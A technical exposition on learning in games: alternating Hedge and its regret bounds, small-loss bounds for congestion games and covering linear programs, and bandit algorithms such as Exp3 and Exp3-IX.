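Suppose that η = 0.1, x_t = (1/4, 3/4) and the losses are (1, 0). Hedge's expected loss is 0.25000 before the update and 0.23172 after it, and the continuous learner's loss is 0.24078. The continuous learner's loss is therefore 0.00922 below the first value and 0.00906 above the second. Both gaps are close to the predicted (0.1/2) × 0.1875 = 0.00938, and they differ by only 0.00016.

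Some of the charge remains because the variance changes slightly during the update. If Var_{t,s} is the variance after a fraction s of the update, Hait and colleagues' formulas give

c_t − b_t = η ∫₀¹ (1 − 2s) Var_{t,s} ds.

The first half of the update counts positively and the second half negatively, so a constant variance would give exactly zero. The variance actually changes at a rate of η times the third central moment, Σ_i x_t(i)(ℓ_t(i) − ℓ̄_t)³, and the remainder is about η²/6 times that moment. It is positive when a few unlikely actions have large losses, as in the example. For losses between 0 and 1 it never exceeds η²/62, which gives

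R_T^alt ≤ 2(ln N)/η + η²T/62.

The second-order term grows like η²T here, rather than ηT as in the ordinary bound. The learner can therefore use a higher learning rate, of order (ln N / T)^(1/3), which gives alternating regret of order (ln N)^(2/3) T^(1/3). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.24 and the bound is about 28. Alternating regret counts every round twice, so half this bound, 14, is the fair figure to compare with the ordinary bound of 107.

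The same identities explain why the outward drift stops. If some equilibrium uses every action, the summed divergence D changes in each round by η(d_t − b_t) instead of η(c_t + d_t), where d_t is again player 2's charge and b_t is player 1's saving. In matching pennies, the increases and decreases in D balance out over each loop.

### What plain Hedge achieves

Wibisono and colleagues proved the T^(1/3) bound for two-player zero-sum games, which means the average strategies come within order T^(−2/3) of equilibrium. Their theorem covers mirror descent, a family of learning rules that includes Hedge. They track an "energy" that stays constant in continuous-time play. It rises when the players update simultaneously and falls when each update responds to the other player's next strategy. When the players alternate, the energy stays nearly constant after a small correction, which is −(η/2)pq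 in matching pennies.

*Alternation makes the adversary weaker in two-player games* (Cevher, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2023) replaces the opponent with an adversary who can choose any losses. The learner's loss in round t is ⟨x_t, ℓ_{t−1} + ℓ_t⟩. This groups the same total differently, since x_t is the strategy after the update on ℓ_{t−1} and before the update on ℓ_t. The learner knows ℓ_{t−1}, half of each round's loss, in advance, and the usual lower bound of order √T no longer holds. The paper gives new algorithms with regret of order T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and of order ln T for two actions.

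Hait and colleagues then pointed out that plain Hedge already achieves the T^(1/3) bound, with a smaller logarithmic factor than that of Cevher and colleagues. The bound holds even against an adversary because the cancellation doesn't depend on where the losses come from.

Hait and colleagues also extended the result to convex losses, where the learner picks a point in a d-dimensional convex set and each loss is a bounded convex function. They run Hedge over all points of the set and play the weighted average point, which gives alternating regret of order d^(2/3) T^(1/3), up to logarithms. The usual regret analysis replaces each loss with its tangent at x_t, which fails for alternating regret because the tangent at x_{t+1} is a different linear function.

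For two-player general-sum games, Hait and colleagues build the joint distribution μ from the 2T strategy pairs (x_t, y_t) and (x_{t+1}, y_t) instead of from the T rounds. The most player 1 can gain by committing to a fixed action is exactly its alternating regret divided by 2T. The same holds for player 2 up to a correction of order 1/T, because the pairs in player 2's alternating regret start and end half a round later. μ is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order T^(−2/3).

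Against an adversary, plain Hedge with a fixed learning rate η can't guarantee alternating regret below order T^(1/3). The sequence that hurts its ordinary regret, in which two actions lose 1 in alternate rounds, adds no alternating regret, because the four scores over each pair of rounds add up to exactly 2, twice the best action's loss. Hait and colleagues instead use three actions that take turns losing 1. For small η, each cycle of three rounds adds about η²/27 to the alternating regret. If one action loses 1 in every round and the other two never lose, the alternating regret is of order 1/η. For any η, at least one of these two three-action sequences gives alternating regret of order T^(1/3) or more.

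### Alternation-aware Hedge

A modified rule removes the dependence on T altogether. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, make fuller use of the fact that the learner knows ℓ_{t−1} when it chooses x_t. Their alternation-aware Hedge, for losses between −1 and 1, first computes

p_t(i) ∝ exp(−L_{t−1}(i)/8 − (ℓ_{t−1}(i) − θ_t)²/32),

where L_{t−1} counts the latest loss once and all earlier losses twice, and θ_t is the average of ℓ_{t−1} under p_t itself. There is always exactly one such θ_t. The learner then plays

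x_t(i) = p_t(i) · (1 − (ℓ_{t−1}(i) − θ_t)/2).

Plain Hedge weights each action only by an exponential function of its total loss. The new rule also penalizes actions whose latest loss was far from average, and then shifts probability toward actions that just did well. The shift is large but temporary. Suppose there are two actions. The first loses 1 in round 1 and nothing afterwards, and the second never loses. The first action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.344 in round 2, then returns to 0.438 in round 3 and stays there. Plain Hedge with η = 1/4 would move it directly to 0.438 in round 2.

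The proof uses a potential, the logarithm of the sum over all actions of

exp(R_{t−1}(i)/8 − (ℓ_{t−1}(i) − θ_t)²/32),

where R_{t−1}(i) is the alternating regret against action i so far. The potential starts at ln N. Tao and Zheng show that its change in round t is a concave function of the unknown next losses, measured from their own center. The maximum is zero, and it occurs when these centered losses are exactly opposite to the previous ones. No choice of ℓ_t can therefore raise the potential. At the end it is at least one eighth of the regret against any action, so

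R_T^alt ≤ 8 ln N

for every T, with no learning rate to tune.

Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, independently found a similar rule with a bound of 10 ln N. Hedge's potential, the logarithm of its total weight, curves upward by an amount proportional to η times the variance, which produces the usual second-order term. Zhang subtracts 2η times the variance of the latest known loss, which makes the potential curve downward. Each round adds back what the previous round subtracted, so the corrections cancel over time.

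The order ln N is the best possible. In each round of Zhang's lower bound, a random half of the surviving actions gets loss −1 and all other actions get loss +1. Because the half is random, the learner's expected loss in each round is at least 1 more than the last survivor's. This can continue for about log₂ N rounds.

For convex losses in d dimensions, Tao and Zheng's continuous version of Hedge has alternating regret of order d ln(1 + T/d), and they prove that no algorithm has a better order in the worst case. Some growth with T is unavoidable even on a two-dimensional disk. But if the losses are linear and the decision set is a polytope, the bound is 8 times the logarithm of the number of corners.

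In two-player games with N actions each, alternation-aware Hedge reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and a coarse correlated equilibrium in general-sum games, with an error of order (ln N)/T in both cases. According to Tao and Zheng, no earlier learning rule of this kind had achieved a 1/T rate for coarse correlated equilibrium, even with two players. The table gives the number of rounds the bounds require in a zero-sum game with ten actions per player and losses between 0 and 1.

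| Guaranteed duality gap | Simultaneous Hedge | Alternating Hedge | Alternation-aware Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 1,600 | 970 |
| 0.001 | 4,600,000 | 49,000 | 9,700 |

### Plain Hedge against itself

The T^(1/3) lower bound for plain Hedge requires an adversary, so it does not apply when the opponent also runs Hedge. Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, prove that when both players of a zero-sum game run unmodified Hedge and update in turn, with a learning rate of order 1/ln T, the sum of their regrets is of order ln T. Katona, Wang and Wibisono had earlier proved a bound of order T^(1/5).

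Both results refine the energy argument. Adding further corrections, in higher powers of η, gives a quantity that alternating play conserves more accurately. The full series of corrections need not converge, so Nan and Kroer stop after about log₂ T terms. With their learning rate, the error per round is then small enough that the total over T rounds stays bounded. Most of the remaining regret bound comes from starting without information, and this part is proportional to 1/η and hence to ln T.

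The constants are very large. With ten actions per player, the bound on the total regret exceeds T for about the first 11 million rounds, even for a payoff matrix of norm 1. For games of ordinary length, the T^(1/3) bound is more informative.

### Where the guarantees stop

A small alternating regret does not imply a small ordinary regret, because half of the score uses a strategy that the learner chose after seeing the loss. If the players play the game after every update, alternating regret measures their actual performance. But a learner who must commit before each new loss vector gets no benefit from that half of the score. The higher learning rate can also hurt such a learner. At η = 0.24, with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the ordinary regret bound is about 310, nearly three times the bound at the rate suited to ordinary regret.

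Alternating regret against an adversary can also be a poor guide to how well a rule works in games. Predictive Regret Matching⁺, a popular rule for solving games, does very well in practice when players alternate. Yet Hait and colleagues construct losses for which its alternating regret is of order √T, worse than plain Hedge's. They conclude that an explanation of its success must use the game's structure.

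The link to equilibrium is also limited to two players. Hait and colleagues see no clear way to extend their result on coarse correlated equilibrium to larger games, and suspect that doing so would require a different order of moves or a new definition of regret. With two players, the opponent's strategy stays fixed while a player updates, so the player's old and new strategies are both scored against the same loss vector. With three players moving in turn, player 1 also faces a loss vector after player 2 has moved but before player 3 has. Only one of player 1's strategies is scored against that vector, so no second score cancels its second-order term.

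## Traffic and covering problems, where costs are small

Two players who take turns benefit because their second-order terms nearly cancel. Players who only want a low total cost, not an exact equilibrium, don't need this cancellation. The small-loss bound is enough, because it keeps each player's loss within a small percentage of its best action's loss, plus an amount that does not grow with the number of rounds.

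### Congestion games and smoothness

In a congestion game, each player chooses a route made up of resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource grows with the number of players who use it. When the players choose routes a = (a_1, …, a_m), player i's cost C_i(a) is the sum of the delays on its route. The total cost C(a) is the sum of all players' costs, and Opt is its smallest possible value. Selfish players may not reach Opt because they ignore the delay they cause others. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by Opt.

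Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a condition under which a bound on this ratio also applies to players who are still learning. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two joint actions a and a*,

Σ_i C_i(a_i*, a_−i) ≤ λ C(a*) + μ C(a).

Each term on the left is the cost to player i if it alone switches to its action in a* while the others keep theirs in a. If a is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so C(a) is at most the left-hand side. If a* is optimal, then C(a) ≤ λ Opt + μ C(a), so for μ < 1 the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

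For linear delays, each resource has a delay αx + β when x players use it, where α and β are nonnegative. Suppose that z players use a resource under a and y players use it under a*. A player who switches to it finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself, so the resource adds at most y(α(z + 1) + β) to the left-hand side. For nonnegative whole numbers,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The two sides are equal when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. The inequality relies on y and z being whole numbers of players, since it fails at y = 1 and z = 1.5. The resource contributes αy² + βy to the total cost of a* and αz² + βz to that of a, so summing over all resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2.5, and some games with linear delays reach this value.

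The argument uses the equilibrium only to show that player i does not gain by switching to one fixed action, a_i*. Low regret gives the same inequality on average over the rounds. Roughgarden's bound therefore extends to coarse correlated equilibria and to any players whose average regret goes to zero.

### Applying the small-loss bound to every player

Now suppose that all m players run Hedge with learning rate η = 2ε, after dividing all costs by a common factor so that each player's cost lies between 0 and 1. The small-loss bound holds for any fixed action, so for player i and its optimal route a_i*,

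(1 − ε) Σ_t ⟨x_t^i, ℓ_t^i⟩ ≤ Σ_t ℓ_t^i(a_i*) + (ln N)/(2ε).

Let C_t be the expected total cost in round t. Adding up over the players and using smoothness in every round gives

(1 − ε) Σ_t C_t ≤ λT Opt + μ Σ_t C_t + m ln N / (2ε).

For ε < 1 − μ, rearranging and dividing by T gives

(1/T) Σ_t C_t ≤ λ/(1 − μ − ε) · Opt + m ln N / (2ε(1 − μ − ε)T).

With linear delays, the factor in front of Opt approaches 2.5 as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 2.94, and with ten routes the second term is about 20m/T. This is 0.02 per player after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000.

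This error falls like 1/T even though no player predicts the next loss. If L is a player's total expected loss, the player's regret is at most εL + (ln N)/(2ε). The usual analysis counts both terms as error and balances them by shrinking ε like 1/√T. Here ε stays fixed. The first term is proportional to the player's cost, so it is absorbed into the factor multiplying Opt, and only the second term, a constant, is left to be divided by T.

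In exchange, the players' guarantee weakens from 2.5 to 2.94 times the optimum, and playing longer does not improve it. A player's regret may also grow in proportion to T, so with ε = 0.1 the player might save up to about a tenth of its cost by committing to one route. Making ε smaller in longer games removes both problems but brings back an error of order 1/√T.

The trade is worthwhile when costs are small compared with their possible range. The table shows how many rounds are needed for the bounds to guarantee an average total cost of at most three times the optimum, with linear delays and ten routes. The worst-case column uses the regret bound √(T ln N / 2).

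| Optimal cost per player | Worst-case regret bound | Small-loss bound, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 252 |
| 0.1 | 1,040 | 1,260 |
| 0.01 | 104,000 | 12,600 |
| 0.001 | 10.4 million | 126,000 |

If the optimal cost per player falls by a factor of ten, the number of rounds required by the first bound grows a hundredfold, and the number required by the second grows only tenfold. Small costs are common in traffic because the scale must allow for every driver taking the same road. If a road's delay is proportional to its traffic, 100 drivers on it each face 100 times the delay of a driver alone on the road.

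### Low approximate regret

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, isolate the one property of Hedge that this argument needs. A learner has low approximate regret if, for every action k,

(1 − ε) Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ ≤ Σ_t ℓ_t(k) + A/ε,

where A depends on N and possibly on T. The bound on total cost then holds with A in place of (ln N)/2. Foster and colleagues prove the condition for Hedge with η = ε and A = ln N, twice the value from the sharper second-order bound. Optimistic Hedge satisfies it with A = 8 ln N.

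Many other learners qualify because any regret bound of the form √(LA) implies the condition. For every positive ε,

√(LA) ≤ (εL + A/ε)/2.

A learner with such a bound satisfies the condition for all ε at once, so it doesn't have to choose ε in advance. Hazan and Kale's rule and Squint are examples, as is Hedge with a suitably tuned learning rate. If all players use such learners, their total cost satisfies the bound for the best ε. Each player also keeps its √T regret bound against an adversary, so play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Chen and Peng extend the result to learners with low swap regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by consistently replacing each action with another. Their construction multiplies A by N.

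Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire proved an earlier, weaker result of this kind in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015). They also combine a small-loss bound with smoothness, but their limit is 1 + 1/μ times λ/(1 − μ). For linear delays this factor is 4, so they guarantee only ten times the optimum. Their main method, which predicts losses, reaches λ/(1 − μ) itself at a rate of 1/T, but it requires players to know their expected costs.

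Drivers normally see the delays caused by the other drivers' actual choices. To calculate expected delays, a driver would need to know every other driver's action probabilities and, in a general game, average over up to N^(m−1) combinations of actions. The small-loss bound holds for any sequence of losses, so Foster and colleagues can apply it directly to the delays that occur.

They illustrate the difference with two players and two identical resources, where each player's cost is the number of players on its resource. If both start with probability 1/2 on each resource and learn from expected costs, neither ever changes its probabilities, and they choose the same resource in half the rounds on average. If the players learn from actual choices instead, the symmetry can break. When they pick different resources in the first round, each finds that the other's resource would have cost more,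 so both become more likely to choose the resource they used.

Random choices also make the actual total cost fluctuate around its expected value. But when costs are between 0 and 1, the variance of a player's cost in a round is at most its expected cost. Foster and colleagues can therefore bound the fluctuations, like the second-order term, by a small percentage of the cost plus an amount that hardly grows with T. The 1/T rate then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with larger constants and an extra term of order ln(m ln T / δ).

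If players see only the cost of the action they chose, the same bound on expected total cost holds with a larger A. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which A is of order N ln T. Exp3, the best-known adaptation of Hedge to this kind of feedback, does not seem to satisfy the condition. In *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (2017), Lykouris, Sridharan and Tardos extend small-loss guarantees to players who also see the costs of some neighboring actions. However, *A Closer Look at Small-loss Bounds for Bandits with Graph Feedback* (2020) proves that no algorithm can achieve typical small-loss bounds under some kinds of feedback, in which a player can learn an action's cost only by playing certain other actions.

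### Players who come and go

The drivers in real traffic change over time. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (2015), Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos replace each player with probability p in every round, and the newcomer may have different routes and costs. The optimal joint action then changes as well, so a player needs low regret against a sequence of actions instead of a single fixed one.

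Plain Hedge adapts too slowly for this. Suppose η = 0.2 and one of two routes has cost 0.5 more than the other for 10,000 rounds. The worse route's probability falls to about e^(−1000), and if the difference then reverses, Hedge takes another 10,000 rounds to return to even odds. Foster and colleagues therefore use Noisy Hedge, which mixes a uniform distribution into the probabilities after each update, with weight 1/T. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the worse route's probability never falls below 1/20,000, and Noisy Hedge returns to about even odds after roughly 100 rounds.

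Each change in the comparison actions adds a term of order ln(NT)/ε to a player's bound. The total cost therefore stays low only if some near-optimal joint action changes slowly as players come and go. Suppose that one replacement changes the near-optimal actions of κ players on average, and that every player's cost is at least γ. The additional error is then at most a fraction ε of the optimum if, apart from constants,

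p ≤ ε²γ / (κ ln(NT)).

The earlier result by Lykouris and colleagues had γ² in place of γ. For 100 players with ten routes each, T = 10,000, ε = γ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the new condition allows about one replacement every 230 rounds, compared with one every 2,300 under the old condition.

If the near-optimal joint action costs ρ times the optimum, the guarantee weakens by a factor of ρ. In a market where bidders come and go and each wants one item, Foster and colleagues guarantee a total value of about 1/3.16 of the maximum. With a fixed set of bidders, the guarantee for first-price auctions is 1/1.58 of the maximum.

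### What a bound on the ratio leaves out

Some games are not smooth for any λ and μ. In Roughgarden's example, players build the links of a network, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. Even if both a and a* produce connected networks, the network may become disconnected when one player switches from a to a*.

In smooth games, the ratio also depends on costs that do not affect how anyone learns. Adding the same constant to all costs moves the ratio closer to 1, but Hedge plays as before. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a constant can have a much larger effect. A machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each further task has a delay of 2x − 1 for x tasks. This delay is positive for every possible load, but its intercept is negative, so the bound of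 2.5 does not apply. Once such delays are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players who each have two actions.

Piliouras and colleagues also find that the bound can be too pessimistic. In standard examples where the worst equilibrium costs 2.5 times the optimum, that equilibrium is unstable, and many learning rules move away from it. The proof for Hedge doesn't use this instability because it covers every low-regret outcome.

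Another criticism is that scaling the costs can make players learn too slowly. If the largest possible delay is 100 minutes, a learning rate of 0.1 on the scaled costs is only 0.001 per minute, so players hardly react to ordinary delays. Piliouras and colleagues study very large populations with delays that grow like the pth power of traffic, using gradient-based rules instead of Hedge. When players adjust their learning rates to the delays they experience, play can become chaotic or oscillate, with an average cost of 2^p times the optimum. The worst equilibrium has a much lower cost, of order p/ln p times the optimum. The small-loss argument for Hedge also fails if players react too strongly, because it requires ε to be less than 1 − μ on the scaled costs.

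### Covering linear programs

Small losses also help when Hedge is used to solve linear programs, which are problems of finding quantities that satisfy a set of linear constraints. In a covering program, every constraint requires at least a certain amount of something, and increasing a quantity never makes a constraint harder to satisfy. For example, suppose that someone wants to buy food on a fixed budget and get enough of each of N nutrients. Let g_k(z) be the amount of nutrient k in purchase z, divided by the amount required. The task is to find an affordable z with g_k(z) ≥ 1 for every k.

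*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) uses multiplicative weights to derive Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos's framework for such problems. Hedge plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who best-responds. Its actions are the constraints, so x_t assigns a probability to each nutrient. The opponent picks the purchase z_t with the largest weighted average Σ_k x_t(k)g_k(z_t), which here means spending the whole budget on one food. A purchase that meets every constraint would make this average at least 1 for any weights, so if the best purchase gives an average below 1, the problem has no solution.

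Otherwise, each constraint k incurs the loss ℓ_t(k) = g_k(z_t). Plentiful nutrients have large losses, so Hedge lowers their weights and later purchases shift toward scarce ones. The final answer is the average purchase z̄.

Let ρ, called the width, be the largest value any g_k(z) can take. Then ℓ_t(k)² ≤ ρℓ_t(k), so the second-order term is at most ηρ/2 times Hedge's total loss, and for every constraint k

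(1 − ηρ/2) Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ ≤ Σ_t g_k(z_t) + (ln N)/η.

The opponent ensures that Hedge's expected loss is at least 1 in each round. For ηρ < 2, dividing by T therefore gives

g_k(z̄) ≥ 1 − ηρ/2 − (ln N)/(ηT).

With η = ε/ρ, the first error is ε/2. The second is also ε/2 after

T = 2ρ ln N / ε²

rounds, and z̄ then supplies at least a fraction 1 − ε of every requirement.

A bound that uses only the range of the losses would replace ηρ/2 with ηρ²/8 and require ρ² ln N / (2ε²) rounds. For 1,000 constraints, ρ = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3.5 million rounds, while the small-loss bound requires about 138,000. If we divide all losses by ρ, Hedge's loss only has to be at least 1/ρ per round, so a large width corresponds to a small optimal cost in the traffic example.

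Arora and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order using the prod algorithm. Its second-order term depends on the losses of the comparison constraint, which also lets them handle more general linear programs. If every constraint can fall short by at most l and exceed its target by at most ρ, the algorithm needs on the order of lρ ln N / ε² rounds. A covering constraint can fall short by at most 1, so l = 1. *Adaptive Sparsification for Linear Programming* (2025) also uses this asymmetry, with a one-sided measure of width that equals 1 for pure covering problems.

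Even if the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the width ρ, it can be too large. In a network flow problem, if the method sends all the flow along one path in each round, the width is the total flow divided by the smallest edge capacity. For a flow of a million units and an edge of capacity 1, the width is a million. Garg and Könemann instead send only as much flow as the narrowest edge on the path can carry, so no edge has a cost above 1 in any round. Their method stops once the flow through some edge reaches (ln M)/η² times its capacity, where M is the number of edges. Each round fills at least one edge to capacity, so the method takes at most about M(ln M)/η² rounds, whatever the capacities are.

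Researchers have since found methods that do not depend on the width. Diakonikolas and Kornowski (2026) report in *Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs* that known lower bounds for methods that rely on an optimizing opponent grow with the width and with 1/ε². Their algorithm instead multiplies vectors by the constraint matrix, and the number of multiplications grows only like 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. It works with the logarithms of the constraints, so multiplying all of them by the same number only adds a constant, which does not affect the error.

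## Players who see only the outcome of their own action

A driver who takes one road learns how long it took, but not how long the others would have taken. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In each round the player draws one action i_t from its mixed strategy x_t and sees only the loss ℓ_t(i_t). Hedge still works if the player fills in the missing losses with estimates. Some of these estimates are very large, so the regret bound must hold however large the losses are.

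### Estimating the missing losses

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced Exp3, the "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". They wrote it for rewards. The version for losses, which Neu (2015) describes in *Explore no more*, is simpler. After each round, the player sets

ℓ̂_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/x_t(i) if i = i_t, and ℓ̂_t(i) = 0 otherwise,

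and gives these estimates to Hedge as if they were the real losses.

Dividing by the probability makes up for all the rounds in which the player doesn't see the action. Given the past, the expected estimate for action i is

x_t(i) · ℓ_t(i)/x_t(i) + (1 − x_t(i)) · 0 = ℓ_t(i),

so the estimates are unbiased. For example, if a player has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the losses are (0.5, 0.2), the estimates are (0.56, 0) nine times out of ten and (0, 2) the rest of the time. They average out to (0.5, 0.2), although neither pair is close to it.

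The estimates are never negative, but they can be as large as 1/x_t(i), and Hedge's probabilities can become exponentially small. The squared-loss theorem needs only nonnegative losses, so it applies to every run of Exp3, whichever actions the player happens to draw:

Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ̂_t⟩ − Σ_t ℓ̂_t(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t ⟨x_t, ℓ̂_t²⟩.

Only the action that the player drew has a nonzero estimate, so ⟨x_t, ℓ̂_t⟩ is exactly ℓ_t(i_t), the loss that the player incurred.

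### Why the huge estimates do little harm

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected second-order term in one round is

E⟨x_t, ℓ̂_t²⟩ = Σ_i x_t(i) · x_t(i) · (ℓ_t(i)/x_t(i))² = Σ_i ℓ_t(i)² ≤ N.

One factor x_t(i) is the chance of drawing the action, and the other is the weight that Hedge's bound gives to its square. Together they cancel the x_t(i)² in the denominator. If the losses don't depend on the player's draws, the expected regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηNT/2, and setting η = √(2 ln N / (NT)) gives

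√(2TN ln N).

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679. The same theorem gives 215 for a player who sees every loss, so the limited feedback multiplies the bound by √N.

If an action has probability 0.01 and loss 1, its estimated loss is 100 when the player draws it. The square of that estimate is 10,000, which becomes 100 when weighted by the action's probability. The player draws the action about once in a hundred rounds, so it adds an average of 1 per round to the sum of weighted squares. An action with probability 0.0001 and the same loss also adds an average of 1 per round, but in larger amounts and less often.

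Without the weights, the first action would add 100 per round on average and the second 10,000. The player could limit this only by keeping every probability above some minimum. If it spent a fraction γ of the rounds on random exploration, each probability would be at least γ/N and the unweighted squares would add up to at most N²/γ per round. The exploration itself could add as much as γT to the regret. Choosing γ to best balance these two effects gives regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

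Alon and colleagues study problems in which this worse rate is unavoidable. Let P_t(i) be the probability that the player sees the loss of action i, whether or not it plays i. If the player divides observed losses by P_t(i), the expected second-order term becomes

Σ_i x_t(i) ℓ_t(i)² / P_t(i).

The sum is at most 1 under full information, where P_t(i) = 1, and at most N under bandit feedback, where P_t(i) = x_t(i). If the player instead sees losses only when it plays one special action, whose loss is always 1, then P_t(i) is the same small number for every action and the weights no longer cancel it. In this case, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than T^(2/3).

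The opposite case is a player who sees every loss except its own. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who hears about crimes everywhere except where he is standing, because his presence deters them. Here P_t(i) = 1 − x_t(i), which is close to zero for an action that the player nearly always chooses. Their refined bound for Hedge multiplies the square by x_t(i)(1 − x_t(i)), which cancels this denominator too, so the regret is of order √(T ln N), the same as under full information.

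### Rewards, common losses and the best possible rate

Large estimates are more dangerous for rewards than for losses, because a huge reward can multiply an action's weight without limit. Auer and colleagues therefore mix the uniform distribution into the player's strategy, which keeps each estimated reward below 1/η. They also want the player to keep trying actions whose early rewards happened to be low. The loss version does some of this automatically, because an action loses weight only when the player draws it. Auer and colleagues' regret bound is 2.63√(TN ln N), or about 1,260 in the example.

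Unlike Hedge under full information, Exp3 reacts to losses that all actions share. If ten actions all lose 1 in every round, it gives an estimate of 10 to whichever action it draws first and zero to the other nine, then shifts its probability accordingly. The variance of the estimates under x_t is on average

Σ_i (1 − x_t(i)) ℓ_t(i)²,

which is 9 in the first round even though the true losses don't vary at all. Two players can therefore have a large second-order term even at an equilibrium, where all the actions they use have the same expected loss.

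Auer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(NT), so Exp3 is within a factor of order √(ln N) of the best. Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF algorithm removes this factor. It uses the same kind of estimates, but picks the strategy x that minimizes

⟨x, total estimated losses⟩ − (2/η_t) Σ_i √x(i), with η_t = 1/(2√t).

This rule in effect weights the squared estimate of action i by x_t(i)^(3/2) instead of x_t(i), so the action adds about √x_t(i) ℓ_t(i)² on average. These terms add up to at most √N. Unlike Exp3's terms, they become small for actions that the player rarely uses.

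### When the opponent reacts to the player's luck

An oblivious opponent fixes all the losses in advance. In a game, the opponent usually sees some consequence of the actions that the player drew and adapts to it, so the later losses depend on the player's own luck. The estimates are still unbiased given the past, and the calculation above still holds for each fixed action k. But what it bounds is the pseudo-regret,

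max_k E[Σ_t ℓ_t(i_t) − Σ_t ℓ_t(k)],

which compares the player with the action that is best on average over all possible runs. The actual regret compares it with the best action in the run that took place. The two have the same expected value against an oblivious opponent, but can differ greatly against an adaptive one.

Suppose there are two actions and both have loss 0 in round 1. From then on, the opponent gives loss 1 to the action the player drew in round 1 and loss 0 to the other. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round loses (T − 1)/2 on average. So does each fixed action, since it is equally likely to be the bad one or the good one. The pseudo-regret is therefore zero. Yet in every run one action never loses, so the expected actual regret is (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. Exp3 would learn to avoid the bad action here, but a bound on pseudo-regret isn't enough to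 prove that.

Bounding the actual regret is harder because the loss estimates fluctuate widely. If an action always loses 1 and is played with probability 0.01 in every round, its loss estimates over 10,000 rounds add up to 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 995, which is larger than the bound of 679. If the best action's loss estimates are too high, Exp3 may stop playing it.

Auer and colleagues' solution is Exp3.P, which works with rewards. It adds a bonus of β/x_t(i) to every action's estimated reward, and the bonus is larger for actions with more uncertain estimates. With high probability, no action's total estimated reward then falls far below its true total. The algorithm also needs uniform exploration, and Neu notes that such methods typically explore in about √(NT) rounds. This is wasteful if most actions are bad.

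Neu's Exp3-IX drops the exploration and changes only the estimate, to

ℓ̃_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/(x_t(i) + γ) if i = i_t, and 0 otherwise.

*Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this method, called implicit exploration, as "merely pretending to explore". With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Neu's setting γ = η/2 is about 0.0034. An action with probability 0.01 and loss 1 gets an estimate of 75 instead of 100, while one with probability 1/2 and the same loss gets 1.99 instead of 2. The method therefore underestimates mainly the losses of actions that are rarely chosen, and no estimate can exceed 1/γ, or about 295.

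The proof rests on the inequality

ℓ̃_t(i) ≤ (1/(2γ)) ln(1 + 2γ ℓ̂_t(i)).

Multiplying by 2γ, exponentiating and taking the expected value gives

E[exp(2γ ℓ̃_t(i))] ≤ 1 + 2γ ℓ_t(i) ≤ exp(2γ ℓ_t(i)).

It follows that exp(2γ Σ_t (ℓ̃_t(i) − ℓ_t(i))) has an expected value of at most 1, so it is rarely large. With probability at least 1 − δ, no action's total estimate exceeds its true total loss by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ). The player also underestimates its own losses, which costs about as much as the original second-order term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual regret is at most

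2√(2NT ln N) + (√(2NT/ln N) + 1) ln(2/δ).

In the example, this bound is about 2,450 for a probability of 95%. The algorithm's settings don't depend on δ, so averaging over all values of δ also bounds the expected actual regret, at about 1,860. Both bounds hold even against an adaptive opponent.

### Two players who learn from outcomes

Suppose both players of a zero-sum game run Exp3. Player 1 draws i_t, player 2 draws j_t, and each sees only the outcome A(i_t, j_t), perhaps with noise. The estimates are still unbiased for the expected losses A y_t. With ten actions each, the bound guarantees a duality gap of 0.01 after about 1.8 million rounds, compared with 46,000 for Hedge under full information.

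Even this guarantee applies only to the expected average strategies, found by averaging over many independent runs. The average strategies from a single run may be farther from equilibrium, and bounding their gap requires the actual regret. The chapter on games in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) therefore assumes low regret against adaptive opponents.

Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, gave an early improvement on the 1/√T rate. When both players use their algorithm, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Each player predicts that an action's loss will equal the last one observed for it, and estimates only the difference. These differences are small if both players change their strategies slowly. The regret bound also contains a negative term that grows in size as a player's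 own strategy moves, which offsets the error this movement causes in the opponent's predictions.

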